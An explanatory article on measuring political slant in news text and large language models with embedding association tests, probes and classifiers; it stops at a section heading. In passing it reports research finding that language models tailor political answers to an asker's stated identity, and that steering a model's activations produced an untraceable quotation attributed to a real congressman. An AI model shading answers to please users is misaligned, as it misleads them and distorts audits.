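# Measuring political slant with word-embedding association tests and ideology classifiers, from news text to large language models

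## What measures of political slant assume

Political slant is a systematic tendency of text to favour one political side in its wording, content or stance. Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues found in *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) that scholars have studied slanted news since at least the 1950s without agreeing on one definition. Computational methods for measuring slant include association tests and ideology classifiers. An association test compares how close the words for each political side lie to other words of interest in a numerical map of a vocabulary. An ideology classifier is a model trained on text of known political origin to predict the side of new text. Researchers developed both methods on newspapers, speeches and tweets, and now apply them or close variants to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

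A newspaper's archive is complete before anyone measures it. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) counted politically charged phrases in the 2005 news coverage of 433 American dailies, and the counting could not change the articles. A language model instead writes new text for each prompt a user gives it, and the result depends on the prompt's wording, on chance and on which version of the model the developer is running at the time. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) contrasts search engines, which retrieve pages with identifiable human authors, with language models, which generate text that has none.

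### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. An algorithm learns the numbers from a large body of text, usually by adjusting them until they help to predict a word from its neighbours. As a result, words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, a study of embedding measures in communication research, gives the example of "fluid" and "water", which occur near "flow" more often than "solid" and "steel" do.

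The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings use more numbers per word. Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, used 300 when they trained separate embeddings on the articles of 47 American news outlets.

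To build a political axis from those vectors, they combined the vectors of words such as "conservative" and "right-leaning", did the same for "liberal" and "left-leaning", and subtracted the liberal result from the conservative one. The axis is a direction that runs from the liberal pole to the conservative pole, and the words that define the poles are called seed words. If "honest" has a higher cosine with the axis than "corrupt" does, that outlet's text associates "honest" more strongly than "corrupt" with the conservative pole. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the best known of the association tests, compares average cosines between sets of words without using an axis.

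### How a language model produces text

A language model also turns words into vectors, but it computes new ones for each passage. It uses these vectors to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the model gives "help" a probability of 0.4 and "hurt" a probability of 0.3 after "Raising the minimum wage would", about four runs in ten will continue with "help" and three with "hurt", and the rest of each answer will build on that word. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

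Developers first pre-train a large language model on a huge collection of text, which yields a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows instructions and keeps to the behavioural norms its developer wants. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 84 unfinished sentences. Given "Medicare for All would", the base model continued "be a disaster for the American people", while the instruction-tuned model described "a proposed healthcare reform". The base model leaned the other way on abortion, completing "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The instruction-tuned model called the topic complex and sensitive and began to set out arguments on each side.

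### Three things called political bias

Political bias in a language model may mean bias in its training text, in the structure of the numbers inside it, or in the answers it gives users.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training collections of three openly available models and used classifiers to sort them by political leaning. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned either way, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by factors from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents correlated closely with those in the models' answers (0.88), though this does not by itself show that the documents caused the answers. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces a different kind of bias, such as whose military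 action a model calls justified, to post-training instead of pre-training. Bias may arise differently in domestic policy and geopolitics. In either case, an auditor who has scored the training text still needs to score the model's answers.

As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations. Tam trained probes on the activations that 190,491 tweets by members of Congress produced in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the probe at the eighteenth of the model's 32 layers scores the Republican tweet as more Republican about 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the same model to name the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and many tweets carry no party signal (Tam's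 example is a senator's yearly "Happy Festivus"). Still, the gap suggests that a model can contain political information that doesn't appear in its answers.

Slant in the answers is the only one of the three biases that reaches readers, and the only one that arises when someone asks a question.

### From a concept to a score

Political slant is what social scientists call a construct, an abstraction that they cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea to computer scientists. They call the link between a construct and observable data a measurement model, and they argue that every such model rests on assumptions that researchers should state and test before anyone uses the scores.

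Even height involves assumptions, since someone has to decide whether shoes count. With that settled, Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error:

*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*

The average of many readings approaches *h* only if the errors scatter evenly around zero. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men overstate it more, so an average over thousands of profiles would still be wrong. Similarly, averaging a chatbot's thousand answers to one prompt reduces the noise from random sampling but doesn't remove any bias that the prompt's wording introduced into all of them.

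A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure is suspect. When a chatbot's score changes between two tests, a real change in its slant is often plausible, because the developer may have updated the model in between.

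A slant score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, all matters of degree, and a newspaper slant index can illustrate several of them. The index has face validity if its scores look plausible, for example by placing the *Washington Post* to the left of the *Washington Times*. It has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct, and a phrase count falls short if a paper favours one side through its choice of stories. It lacks discriminant validity if it tracks something else, such as a paper's region. It has predictive validity if it forecasts related facts outside the text, as when Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the papers their index placed on the right sold relatively better in postal districts with more Republicans. An index has hypothesis validity if its scores support what researchers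 already have good reason to believe. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Rozado and al-Gharbi report a correlation above 0.7 between their association scores and human ratings of the outlets' leanings. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can create a false sense of security. Human ratings of slant are a questionable standard. Rozado and al-Gharbi cite research in which Democrats and Republicans watched the same coverage and each group tended to think it favoured the other side's candidate.

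In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the approach from Wallach's earlier work to generative AI. They separate four levels: the loose background concept, an explicit definition, the instrument, and the measurements. For Gentzkow and Shapiro, the background concept is media slant, the definition is resemblance to the language of one party in Congress, the instrument is a procedure for counting and weighting phrases, and the measurement is a number for each newspaper. Critics can then dispute the definition and the arithmetic separately. Wallach and colleagues also point out that social scientists often start from an existing dataset, whereas evaluators of generative AI usually have to decide which outputs to collect.

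### Six assumptions

Inferring that a text leans left or right from a phrase count or an angle between vectors requires six assumptions.

The *fixed-object assumption* is that the thing being measured stays the same no matter who measures it or how often. A second team that counts "estate tax" in the same 2005 articles will get the same count. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six language models 500 strongly partisan survey questions and varied only what the asker said about themselves. With no introduction, the answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to 14–43%.

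The *shared-markers assumption* holds that words which signal a side in the original text signal the same side in the new text. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro use such differences to measure slant in newspapers. The assumption failed for the *Chicago Defender*, whose score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average newspaper's. Much of that score came from the phrase "African American", which is a strong sign of liberal views in a member of Congress but an ordinary term in a newspaper for Black readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out. The assumption can also fail for chatbots, which may use a side's vocabulary only to describe its views. A phrase counter could find conservative vocabulary in two Llama responses about the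 Heritage Foundation. The base version completed a sentence in the Foundation's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government, while the instruction-tuned version, Tam reports, introduced it as "a conservative think tank" and then listed its positions.

Most slant scores also depend on the *single-axis assumption*, that one point between left and right can sum up a political position. An outlet's slant may differ from issue to issue, according to *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021). A newspaper that is conservative on taxes and liberal on immigration would get a middling score that fits neither position. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes that language models predicted with real parliamentary votes and places models and parties in the same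 two-dimensional space. Ceron and colleagues use a single left–right axis for their document counts but acknowledge that this is a simplification.

The *neutral-zero assumption* is that a score of zero means politically neutral. Gentzkow and Shapiro do not make it, because their index compares newspapers with one another, and they say it offers no benchmark of unbiased reporting. The instruction-tuned Llama's internal scores for the 84 prompts averaged 0.169 on Tam's probe, where positive numbers mean Republican. That is about twice the 0.080 average for tweets by Republicans, yet Tam found the model's answers balanced on every political prompt.

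A slant score describes only the text used to compute it, so a general claim about slant needs the *representative-sample assumption*, that this text represents what people read. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out opinion pieces where they could, and they left out all Associated Press stories because some papers do not archive reprinted wire copy. Their index therefore covers a paper's own reporting, but subscribers also read the editorials and wire stories. For chatbots, Wallach and colleagues propose that evaluators first specify which outputs count: all possible ones, those from ordinary use, or those that hostile users provoke. Auditors who ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz, sample its reactions to quiz statements. Its summary of a tax bill may lean differently.

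The last assumption, the *association-to-behaviour assumption*, is that an association found in the vectors shows up as slant in what readers receive. Rozado and al-Gharbi sometimes prefer the word "association" to "bias", because the origin of a link between words in an embedding is often unclear. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* reports a test with human readers. The researchers collected sentences from German news that linked Italians with fear, with admiration or with neither, checked that embedding scores differed accordingly, and asked people for their impressions after reading. The impressions agreed with the scores, but the test concerned a national group rather than a party, and the sentences were chosen to carry the association. In Llama, the partisan direction persists after instruction tuning, even though the model's ordinary answers are balanced. When Tam strengthened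 the activations along that direction, towards the Republican side, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the line to a real congressman, in a quotation that Tam could not trace.

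## Running an association test on political text

The Word Embedding Association Test adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment in which people sort words into categories on a screen as fast as they can. Psychologists compare their reaction times under different pairings of the categories. A participant who sorts faster when "republican" shares a side of the screen with "good" than when it shares one with "bad" seems to associate Republicans with good things. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the reaction times with cosines between word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), which *Science* published in 2017.

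### Computing the effect size

The test needs four lists of words. Lists *X* and *Y* hold the target words, here names for Democrats and for Republicans. Lists *A* and *B* hold the attribute words, here positive and negative ones. Each target word *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

Suppose that in the articles of an invented newspaper, "democrats" has cosines of 0.30 with "honest" and 0.26 with "fair", and of 0.20 with "corrupt" and 0.16 with "cruel". The averages are 0.28 and 0.18, so "democrats" scores 0.10. The same calculation for three more words might give these results:

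| Target word | List | *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) |
|---|---|---|
| democrats | *X* | 0.10 |
| liberals | *X* | 0.06 |
| republicans | *Y* | −0.02 |
| conservatives | *Y* | −0.06 |

The Democratic words average 0.08 and the Republican words −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The effect size *d* is that difference divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together)

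The four scores average 0.02 and lie 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08 from that average. The squares of those distances average 0.004, and the square root of that is about 0.063, which makes *d* about 1.90. As *SWEAT* (2021) explains, a positive result pairs *X* with *A* and *Y* with *B*, and a negative result means the reverse. The highest possible value is 2, which occurs when the words within each list all have the same score.

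The formula can be computed with either of two versions of the standard deviation. According to the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, the original code uses the unbiased version, which divides the sum of squares by one less than the number of words. With that version, the invented newspaper's *d* falls from 1.90 to 1.64. The gap shrinks as the word lists grow, but with short lists, two auditors who choose different versions could publish different effect sizes for the same text.

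The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and it can be large even when the difference in scores is tiny. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.90. It would also be 1.90 if every score were 0.10 higher, although all four words would be closer to the positive words than to the negative ones. A high *d* is therefore not enough to show that a newspaper associates Republicans with bad things, because the newspaper may associate both parties with good things, but Democrats more strongly. Interpreting a WEAT result also requires the separate word scores.

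### Testing whether the difference is chance

To find out how easily chance could produce the difference, the test pools both parties' target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and subtracts the second list's total score from the first's. For the real split this is 0.16 − (−0.08) = 0.24. Four words allow six equal splits, and the other five give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.24. Only the real split reaches 0.24, so the *p*-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. With these lists it can't be lower, however slanted the newspaper is. Three words on each side allow 20 splits, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.05. Eight on each side allow 12,870 splits.

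The original code estimates the *p*-value from a normal curve fitted to the results of 100,000 random splits. For the four invented words, this would give a *p*-value of about 0.05 instead of 0.17, making the result look far more convincing. The *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* materials describe a safer procedure that counts every split when there are 100,000 or fewer.

Caliskan and colleagues note that the "subjects" of their test are words, not people. A low *p*-value means that the two lists of words differ within one embedding, but it doesn't mean that another year of the same newspaper would give the same result. A high *p*-value doesn't prove balance either. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that WEAT can confirm an association but cannot prove that there is none.

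In the original experiments, which did not concern parties, Caliskan and colleagues used pretrained GloVe word vectors, built from 840 billion words of web text. They found that male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (*d* = 1.81, with eight names on each side). They also found that associations can reflect facts. Across 50 occupations, a job title's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job. Similarly, a party's name may lie close to "scandal" because the coverage was hostile or because the party was involved in scandals that year.

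### WEAT in the German parliament

Walter, Kirschner and colleagues (2021), in *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings*, applied WEAT to debates from 1867 to 2020. They split the debates into nine periods and trained a separate embedding on each except the Nazi era, when parliament hardly functioned and left only about 230,000 words. The other periods each had 28 million to 78 million words.

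To measure anti-communism, they used one target list for conservatism, with words such as "tradition" and "order", and another for communism, with words such as "proletariat" and "collectivisation". They adapted both lists for text from after 1949 because the political vocabulary had changed. The attribute lists covered general sentiment, political judgements and propaganda. Averaged over these lists, the WEAT scores peaked between 1949 and 1969, during the early Cold War.

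That timing is plausible, but a second measure showed a different trend. The Embedding Coherence Test averages the vectors in each target list and checks whether the attribute words rank in the same order by similarity to each average. By this measure, the bias kept rising until the 1969–1982 period, dipped, and rose again up to 2020. The word lists may also account for part of the WEAT result. The negative propaganda words include "Kommunist", which is likely to lie close to other words for communism no matter who is speaking.

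Walter and colleagues also measured antisemitism by comparing Christian and Jewish target words. Jewish words kept their association with negative sentiment after the war, even as some other measures of antisemitism fell. They attribute this to debates about the Holocaust and Germany's responsibility for it. A speech mourning murdered Jews places words for Jews near words for death, and the vectors don't record whether the speaker was sympathetic or hostile to Jews.

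### Cable news in an election year

Before WEAT existed, Holtzman, Schott and colleagues ran a similar test on American cable news in *Exploring Media Bias with Semantic Analysis Tools* (2011). They collected the 2008 transcripts filed under "politics" for MSNBC, CNN and Fox News, about 66 million words in total. Their vectors were simpler than most embeddings. For each word of interest, they counted how many sentences it shared with each of a long list of other words, and measured the similarity of two words by the correlation between their counts.

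They then took four words for each side and four for each judgement, such as "republicans", "democrats", "good" and "bad", and computed

[*r*(republicans, good) − *r*(republicans, bad)] − [*r*(democrats, good) − *r*(democrats, bad)]

for all 256 combinations. The average over the combinations is the same as the difference between means in WEAT before the division by the standard deviation, with correlations in place of cosines. The subtraction matters because most words in a transcript may correlate with "good", which is far more common on television than "bad".

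A positive average score indicates a slant in favour of conservatives. Fox News scored 0.021, CNN −0.003 and MSNBC −0.028, the order most viewers would expect. To test the differences, Holtzman and colleagues pooled the sentences of two channels, randomly reassigned them to the channels 1,000 times and recomputed the scores each time. All three channels differed significantly from one another. Unlike WEAT's reshuffling of words, this procedure estimates how much the result depends on the particular sentences broadcast, which is usually what an auditor of a news channel wants to know.

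The researchers compared this method with a count of the think tanks each channel mentioned, weighted by the think tanks' estimated ideology. That count put Fox to the right of the other two channels but could not separate CNN from MSNBC. When the researchers split each channel's transcripts into ten parts, the word associations were more consistent than the think-tank count (0.94 against 0.83, where 1 is perfect). They also report a consistency of 0.99 across the 256 combinations, but those combinations reuse the same 16 words, so some agreement was inevitable.

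The scores are easier to defend as comparisons than as absolute positions. Sean Hannity, a conservative Fox host, scored −0.007, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and his liberal co-host Alan Colmes scored −0.030. The test ordered the two men correctly, but treating zero as neutral would classify Hannity as neutral. Holtzman and colleagues warn against this assumption. For instance, "conservative" can mean "cautious", so praising a cautious decision as "conservative" would raise the Republican score.

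### Projecting words onto a political axis

A political axis compares the same four groups of words by a slightly different route, through the difference between the two poles:

axis = mean conservative vector − mean liberal vector

In a toy embedding with two numbers per word, suppose the conservative average is (3, 1) and the liberal average is (1, 3). The axis is then (2, −2). If "honest" is at (2, 1), its cosine with the axis is (4 − 2) / (√5 × √8), or about 0.32. If "corrupt" is at (1, 2), its cosine is about −0.32. In this text, "honest" is associated with the conservative pole and "corrupt" with the liberal one.

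The two methods rank words identically if the WEAT attribute lists are the conservative and liberal seed words and every word vector has length 1 before the averaging. A word's cosine with the axis then equals its WEAT score *s* divided by the length of the axis, which is the same for every word.

Rozado and al-Gharbi computed one number per news outlet by projecting a list of positive and negative words onto the axis and correlating the words' labels with their cosines. This is also a form of WEAT. When the list contains equally many positive and negative words, the correlation is exactly half of the effect size *d*, computed with the population standard deviation. For example, if two positive words score 0.10 and 0.06 and two negative words score −0.02 and −0.06, the correlation is 0.95, half of 1.90. Like *d*, the correlation measures how consistently an outlet's positive and negative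 words fall on different sides, so an outlet could get a high value from small differences in cosine.

Seed words can also come in pairs. Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020), in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, borrowed a method that others had developed for gender, using pairs such as "she" and "he". The method finds the midpoint of each pair, measures how far each word in the pair lies from it, and looks for the single direction that best captures these differences. Pairs are harder to find for politics than for gender, because English has many words that differ only in gender but few that differ only in being Republican or Democratic.

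### Choosing the text and training the vectors

Ready-made vectors trained on the whole web can't show how one newspaper differs from another, so an auditor who wants to compare outlets usually trains a separate embedding on each outlet's text. The word "liberal" then gets one vector from Fox News and another from the *New York Times*. Caliskan and colleagues preferred ready-made vectors because these left them fewer choices to make and resembled what real applications used.

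Separate training needs a lot of text from each source, and a study by Gordon and colleagues shows what can go wrong with too little. They collected tweets from 576 American politicians' accounts, sorted them into six groups by party and office, and trained vectors on each group. Their score measures how strongly a group's vocabulary lines up with the political axis, in either direction. In both parties, presidential candidates scored higher than members of Congress. The Republican candidates, who included Donald Trump, scored highest, at 0.97.

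The researchers attribute that result to Trump's tweets. However, the group had only four accounts and 3,821 tweets, while every other group had at least 64,000 tweets. A score so close to 1 means that nearly all the words lie along one line, which often happens when vectors have had too little training. The score may therefore reflect the small amount of text more than anything about Trump.

Training settings also vary between studies. One is the window, the number of neighbouring words on each side that the algorithm considers when it learns a vector. Walter and colleagues used 5, Rozado and al-Gharbi used 10, and Rheault and Cochrane (2019), in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, used 20, because politicians tend to develop a topic over several long sentences. Vector length ranged from 100 to 300 numbers. These choices may matter less than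 they seem to. Spirling and Rodriguez (2022), in *Word Embeddings*, varied the window, the vector length and the use of ready-made or locally trained vectors, and found that results were robust, with some caveats, across political texts of various sizes and in several languages.

Decisions about what counts as a word can remove important political language. Standard embeddings have no vectors for phrases, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop pairs such as "gun rights" and "gun control", or "pro life" and "pro choice". Rheault and Cochrane avoided this problem by merging words that often occur together, up to four at a time, before training, so their model had a vector for "civil rights" as well as for "civil" and "rights".

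### Choosing the words

Gordon and colleagues started with the most frequent words in each party's tweets and used their knowledge of American politics to come up with 28 word pairs, of which they kept 20. Some pairs name the parties ("gop" and "dems"), some are rival descriptions of the same thing ("redistricting" and "gerrymandering"), and others name institutions that one side likes better ("fox" and "cnn"). The axis therefore reflects both mentions of a party and the party's own choice of words. For example, "Trumpcare" is on the Republican side of the list, although Democrats used the name to attack a Republican health bill.

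Rozado and al-Gharbi checked their dependence on seed words by building six axes from different material:

- words for personal ideology, such as "conservative" and "left-leaning"
- party names
- the presidents since the Second World War
- 35 influential journalists on each side
- the senators in office in March 2020
- other public figures whom the *Telegraph* had ranked as influential liberals or conservatives

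All six axes correlated substantially with human ratings of the outlets. This is better evidence than a single axis would give, because a list of senators and a list of ideological labels have different weaknesses. An odd meaning of "liberal", for example, affects only the axis that contains the word.

They also tried 19 sentiment lists. For the main analysis they chose a list of 526 personality traits, which agreed with the human ratings slightly better than the others did. Choosing a list this way makes the agreement look a little stronger than it would on fresh data, though the other 18 lists gave similar results.

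A larger problem is that these lists count very different kinds of words as negative. An outlet that describes a group's suffering and one that accuses the group of dishonesty will both associate it with negative words. To separate the two, Rozado and al-Gharbi built an axis from each of 357 pairs of opposites, such as "unselfish" and "selfish", and compared it with the political axis. The conservative pole aligned with words such as "dishonest" and "hostile" in left-leaning outlets, and the liberal pole aligned with words such as "incompetent" and "crooked" in right-leaning ones. The negative words were mostly about bad character rather than victimhood, which supports reading the scores as signs of partisan hostility.

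Individual words remained hard to interpret. One prominent left-leaning outlet strongly associated "illegal" with conservatives. Its journalists may have written about conservatives who broke the law or quoted conservatives on illegal immigration, and the vectors fit either explanation.

### Scores for 47 news outlets

For their main comparison, Rozado and al-Gharbi used more than 10 million articles from 2015 to 2019, from a collection of 27 million dating back to 1975. Before measuring slant, they checked that word vectors trained on news reflect known facts. In an embedding of *New York Times* articles, a party axis placed senators' names on the side of their own party, and a gender axis tracked the share of women in different professions.

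Left-leaning outlets tended to associate positive words with liberals and Democrats and negative words with conservatives and Republicans, and right-leaning outlets did the opposite. These scores agreed with human ratings from AllSides, an organisation that classifies American media by political leaning. A correlation of 0.7 means the two measures share about half their variation, so the method is good at distinguishing the left end of the media from the right end but less dependable for neighbouring outlets. Outlets that AllSides rated as centrist showed the same pattern as those on the left, but more weakly. Whether this reveals a slant in centrist news depends on where neutral lies, which Rozado and al-Gharbi say they cannot locate.

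The researchers used the older articles to look for trends. On the three axes whose seed words were common enough in earlier decades, left-leaning outlets became more partisan between 1975 and 2019. Online articles from right-leaning outlets go back only to 1996, and they showed signs of growing partisanship on just one of the three axes. The mix of outlets also changed over the years, which could create a trend by itself. When the researchers followed the same 11 outlets from 2000, they still found a mild increase in partisanship on the left and nothing conclusive on the right.

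Wire stories complicate the comparison between the two sides. Gentzkow and Shapiro removed Associated Press copy from their newspapers. Rozado and al-Gharbi did not separate wire copy from the outlets' own articles, and they found mild left-leaning associations in the agencies' text. A conservative outlet that reprints a lot of it would look more moderate than its own journalists are. Whether to remove wire copy depends on whether the score should represent what an outlet's journalists write or everything its readers see.

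### Letting the speakers define the axis

Rheault and Cochrane placed parties without choosing political or sentiment words in advance. They trained an embedding model to predict each missing word from its neighbouring words and a label for the speaker's party and the parliament in which the speech took place. For example, given "overcoming barriers to ... and tackling inequalities" and the label "Labour 2005", the model has to predict "work". It learns a vector for the label the same way it learns vectors for the neighbouring words. The label's vector, which they call a party embedding, summarises how that party's language differed at that time.

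They trained such models on debates from the US Congress (1873–2016), the British House of Commons (1935–2014) and the Canadian House of Commons (1901–2018). They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation. In all three countries, the first direction looked like a left–right scale. In Britain, Labour was on one side and the Conservatives on the other, with the Liberal Democrats between them, and Labour moved towards the centre under Tony Blair.

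Rheault and Cochrane compared the US parties' positions since 1921, estimated from speeches, with scores based on how members of Congress voted. The correlation was about 0.92 in both chambers. For every possible pair of positions, such as the Democrats of 1965 and the Democrats of 1995, they also checked whether speeches and votes put the two in the same order. The order matched for about 86% of the pairs in the House and 84% in the Senate.

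The gap between the parties raises both figures. A method that always put Democrats to the left of Republicans, and guessed the order within each party, would get about 75% of the pairs right. The speeches therefore contain information about changes within a party, but less than a correlation of 0.92 suggests. Agreement also depended on the benchmark. It was between 0.87 and 0.98 for expert surveys of party positions, but only between 0.62 and 0.77 for a widely used scale based on election manifestos.

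A researcher who doesn't use seed words has to work out afterwards what each direction means. Because parties and words are in the same space, Rheault and Cochrane could list the words closest to each end of the American scale. The left end had "civil rights", "racism" and "decent housing". The right end had "bureaucracy" and "free enterprise", but also "Kansas", "wheat" and "Missouri River". The scale evidently reflects some geography as well as ideology, since Republicans often represent farming states.

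The second direction differed by country. In the United States it separated North from South, and the two parties swapped positions during the twentieth century. In Britain it separated the governing party from the opposition, even though the model had a separate variable for cabinet members. In Canada it separated the separatist Bloc Québécois from the other parties. A single left–right score would have hidden these divisions, which is a practical reason to doubt the single-axis assumption.

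### Vectors that depend on context

All of these methods give a word one vector for a whole body of text, so "conservative" has the same vector in "a conservative senator" and "a conservative estimate". The vectors inside a language model change with a word's context. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, used Google's language model BERT to study political discussions on Reddit, a website divided into thousands of forums.

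For each year from 2013 to 2019, the researchers took up to 46.6 million comments and 1,000 political terms, such as "abortion" and "social security". They ran the comments through BERT and averaged each term's vectors within each forum. This let them use one model for every forum instead of training a separate embedding for each. The averaging again blurs the individual contexts, but it preserves differences between forums. If one forum mentions immigrants mostly in stories about crime and another mostly in stories about hardship, "immigrants" gets a different average in each.

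BERT's vectors also contain a lot of information about grammar and topic that has nothing to do with ideology. To isolate the political part, Hofmann and colleagues used the fact that people tend to post in forums that share their views. They trained a second model to predict from the vectors which pairs of forums were linked, meaning that they had many users in common, and penalised it for using more dimensions than it needed. The model could discard more than 97% of BERT's 768 dimensions and predict the links almost as well as with all of them. Its accuracy was modest either way. Given a linked and an unlinked pair, it ranked the linked pair higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

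The remaining dimensions, between 6 and 19 depending on the year, form what the researchers call an ideological subspace. The method used no seed words and no labels showing which forums were left-wing. The opposites that the subspace captured best included "immoral" and "moral", "biased" and "impartial", and "autocratic" and "democratic". "North" and "south" were among those it captured worst.

Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could use the subspace to tell a socialist forum from a conservative one. It was right about 95% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2016, but only 62% in 2019. With all of BERT's dimensions, accuracy in 2019 was still 84%, so the language of the two forums still differed. But the main division among Reddit's political forums seems to have changed. After 2016, the subspace separated forums that supported Donald Trump from forums that opposed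 him. An axis built from "liberal" and "conservative" would have kept producing scores throughout those years without revealing that the forums had largely regrouped around a different conflict.

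## Checking association scores for errors

An association test returns a score for any text and any lists of words, even when the score is meaningless. Scores can be misleading because of the choice of words, how often the words occur, the algorithm used to train the vectors, or text that reports opinions its writer doesn't share. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from tests of gender and racial bias, where a correct answer is easier to describe. Tests of political parties use the same arithmetic, so they can produce the same errors, though the size of the errors may differ.

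### Seed words

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier research. Some lists included words that could skew a test's result. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test for a link between women and housework would tend to find one in almost any text. A list of unpleasant words included "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", which may occur near a group's name because of the group's circumstances rather than because the writer dislikes the group.

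Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by imagining a scholar who asks whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained vectors on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and 136,000 reviews of history and biography, and measured how close six published lists of female words came to a set of unpleasant words. One list included "woman" and "she", and another included "nun", "heroine" and "actress". The lists all gave similar results in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so the two genres looked alike with some lists and clearly different with others. The scholar could not have detected this problem from a *p*-value, because WEAT's reshuffling only rearranges words already on the lists.

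When word lists are very short, changing the attribute words can reverse the result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared "door" with "curtain". "Door" was the more male word when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female word when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2 both times, the highest possible. With one target word on each side, it is always 2 or −2, because two scores always lie one standard deviation from their average.

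Ethayarajh and his co-authors also describe these results as highly significant, with *p*-values of 0. They get 0 by counting only the splits that score higher than the real one, and two words allow only two splits. If the real split counts too, as in the invented newspaper example, the *p*-value is 0.5. Their example is a good reason to avoid one-word lists, but it doesn't show that a test with 20 words on each side would be as easy to reverse.

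The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" mostly reflects gender, but political word pairs usually differ in more than politics. Gordon and colleagues paired "hoax" with "investigation", and subtracting one vector from the other captures the difference between a fraud and an official inquiry as well as the difference between the parties. In a local newspaper, "hoax" might occur mainly in stories about false bomb threats and "investigation" in crime reports, so an axis built from the pair would partly separate two kinds of crime story. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs are specific to one political community at one time, in this case the United States in 2019.

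Shuffling the word pairs shows whether the pairing matters. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant direction among the differences between gendered words. It disappeared when they matched the female words with the wrong male words. For social class pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling produced a stronger direction than the intended pairing. A strong direction therefore does not by itself show that the pairs isolate the intended concept.

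Lists can also leave out the word that one side prefers. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, give the example of liberal media that write "immigrant" where conservative media write "alien". A list with only "immigrant" would miss much of what conservative outlets publish about the same people. The remedy for all these problems is to repeat the test with different kinds of lists, as Rozado and al-Gharbi did with their six political axes, and publish the full range of results.

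### Word frequency

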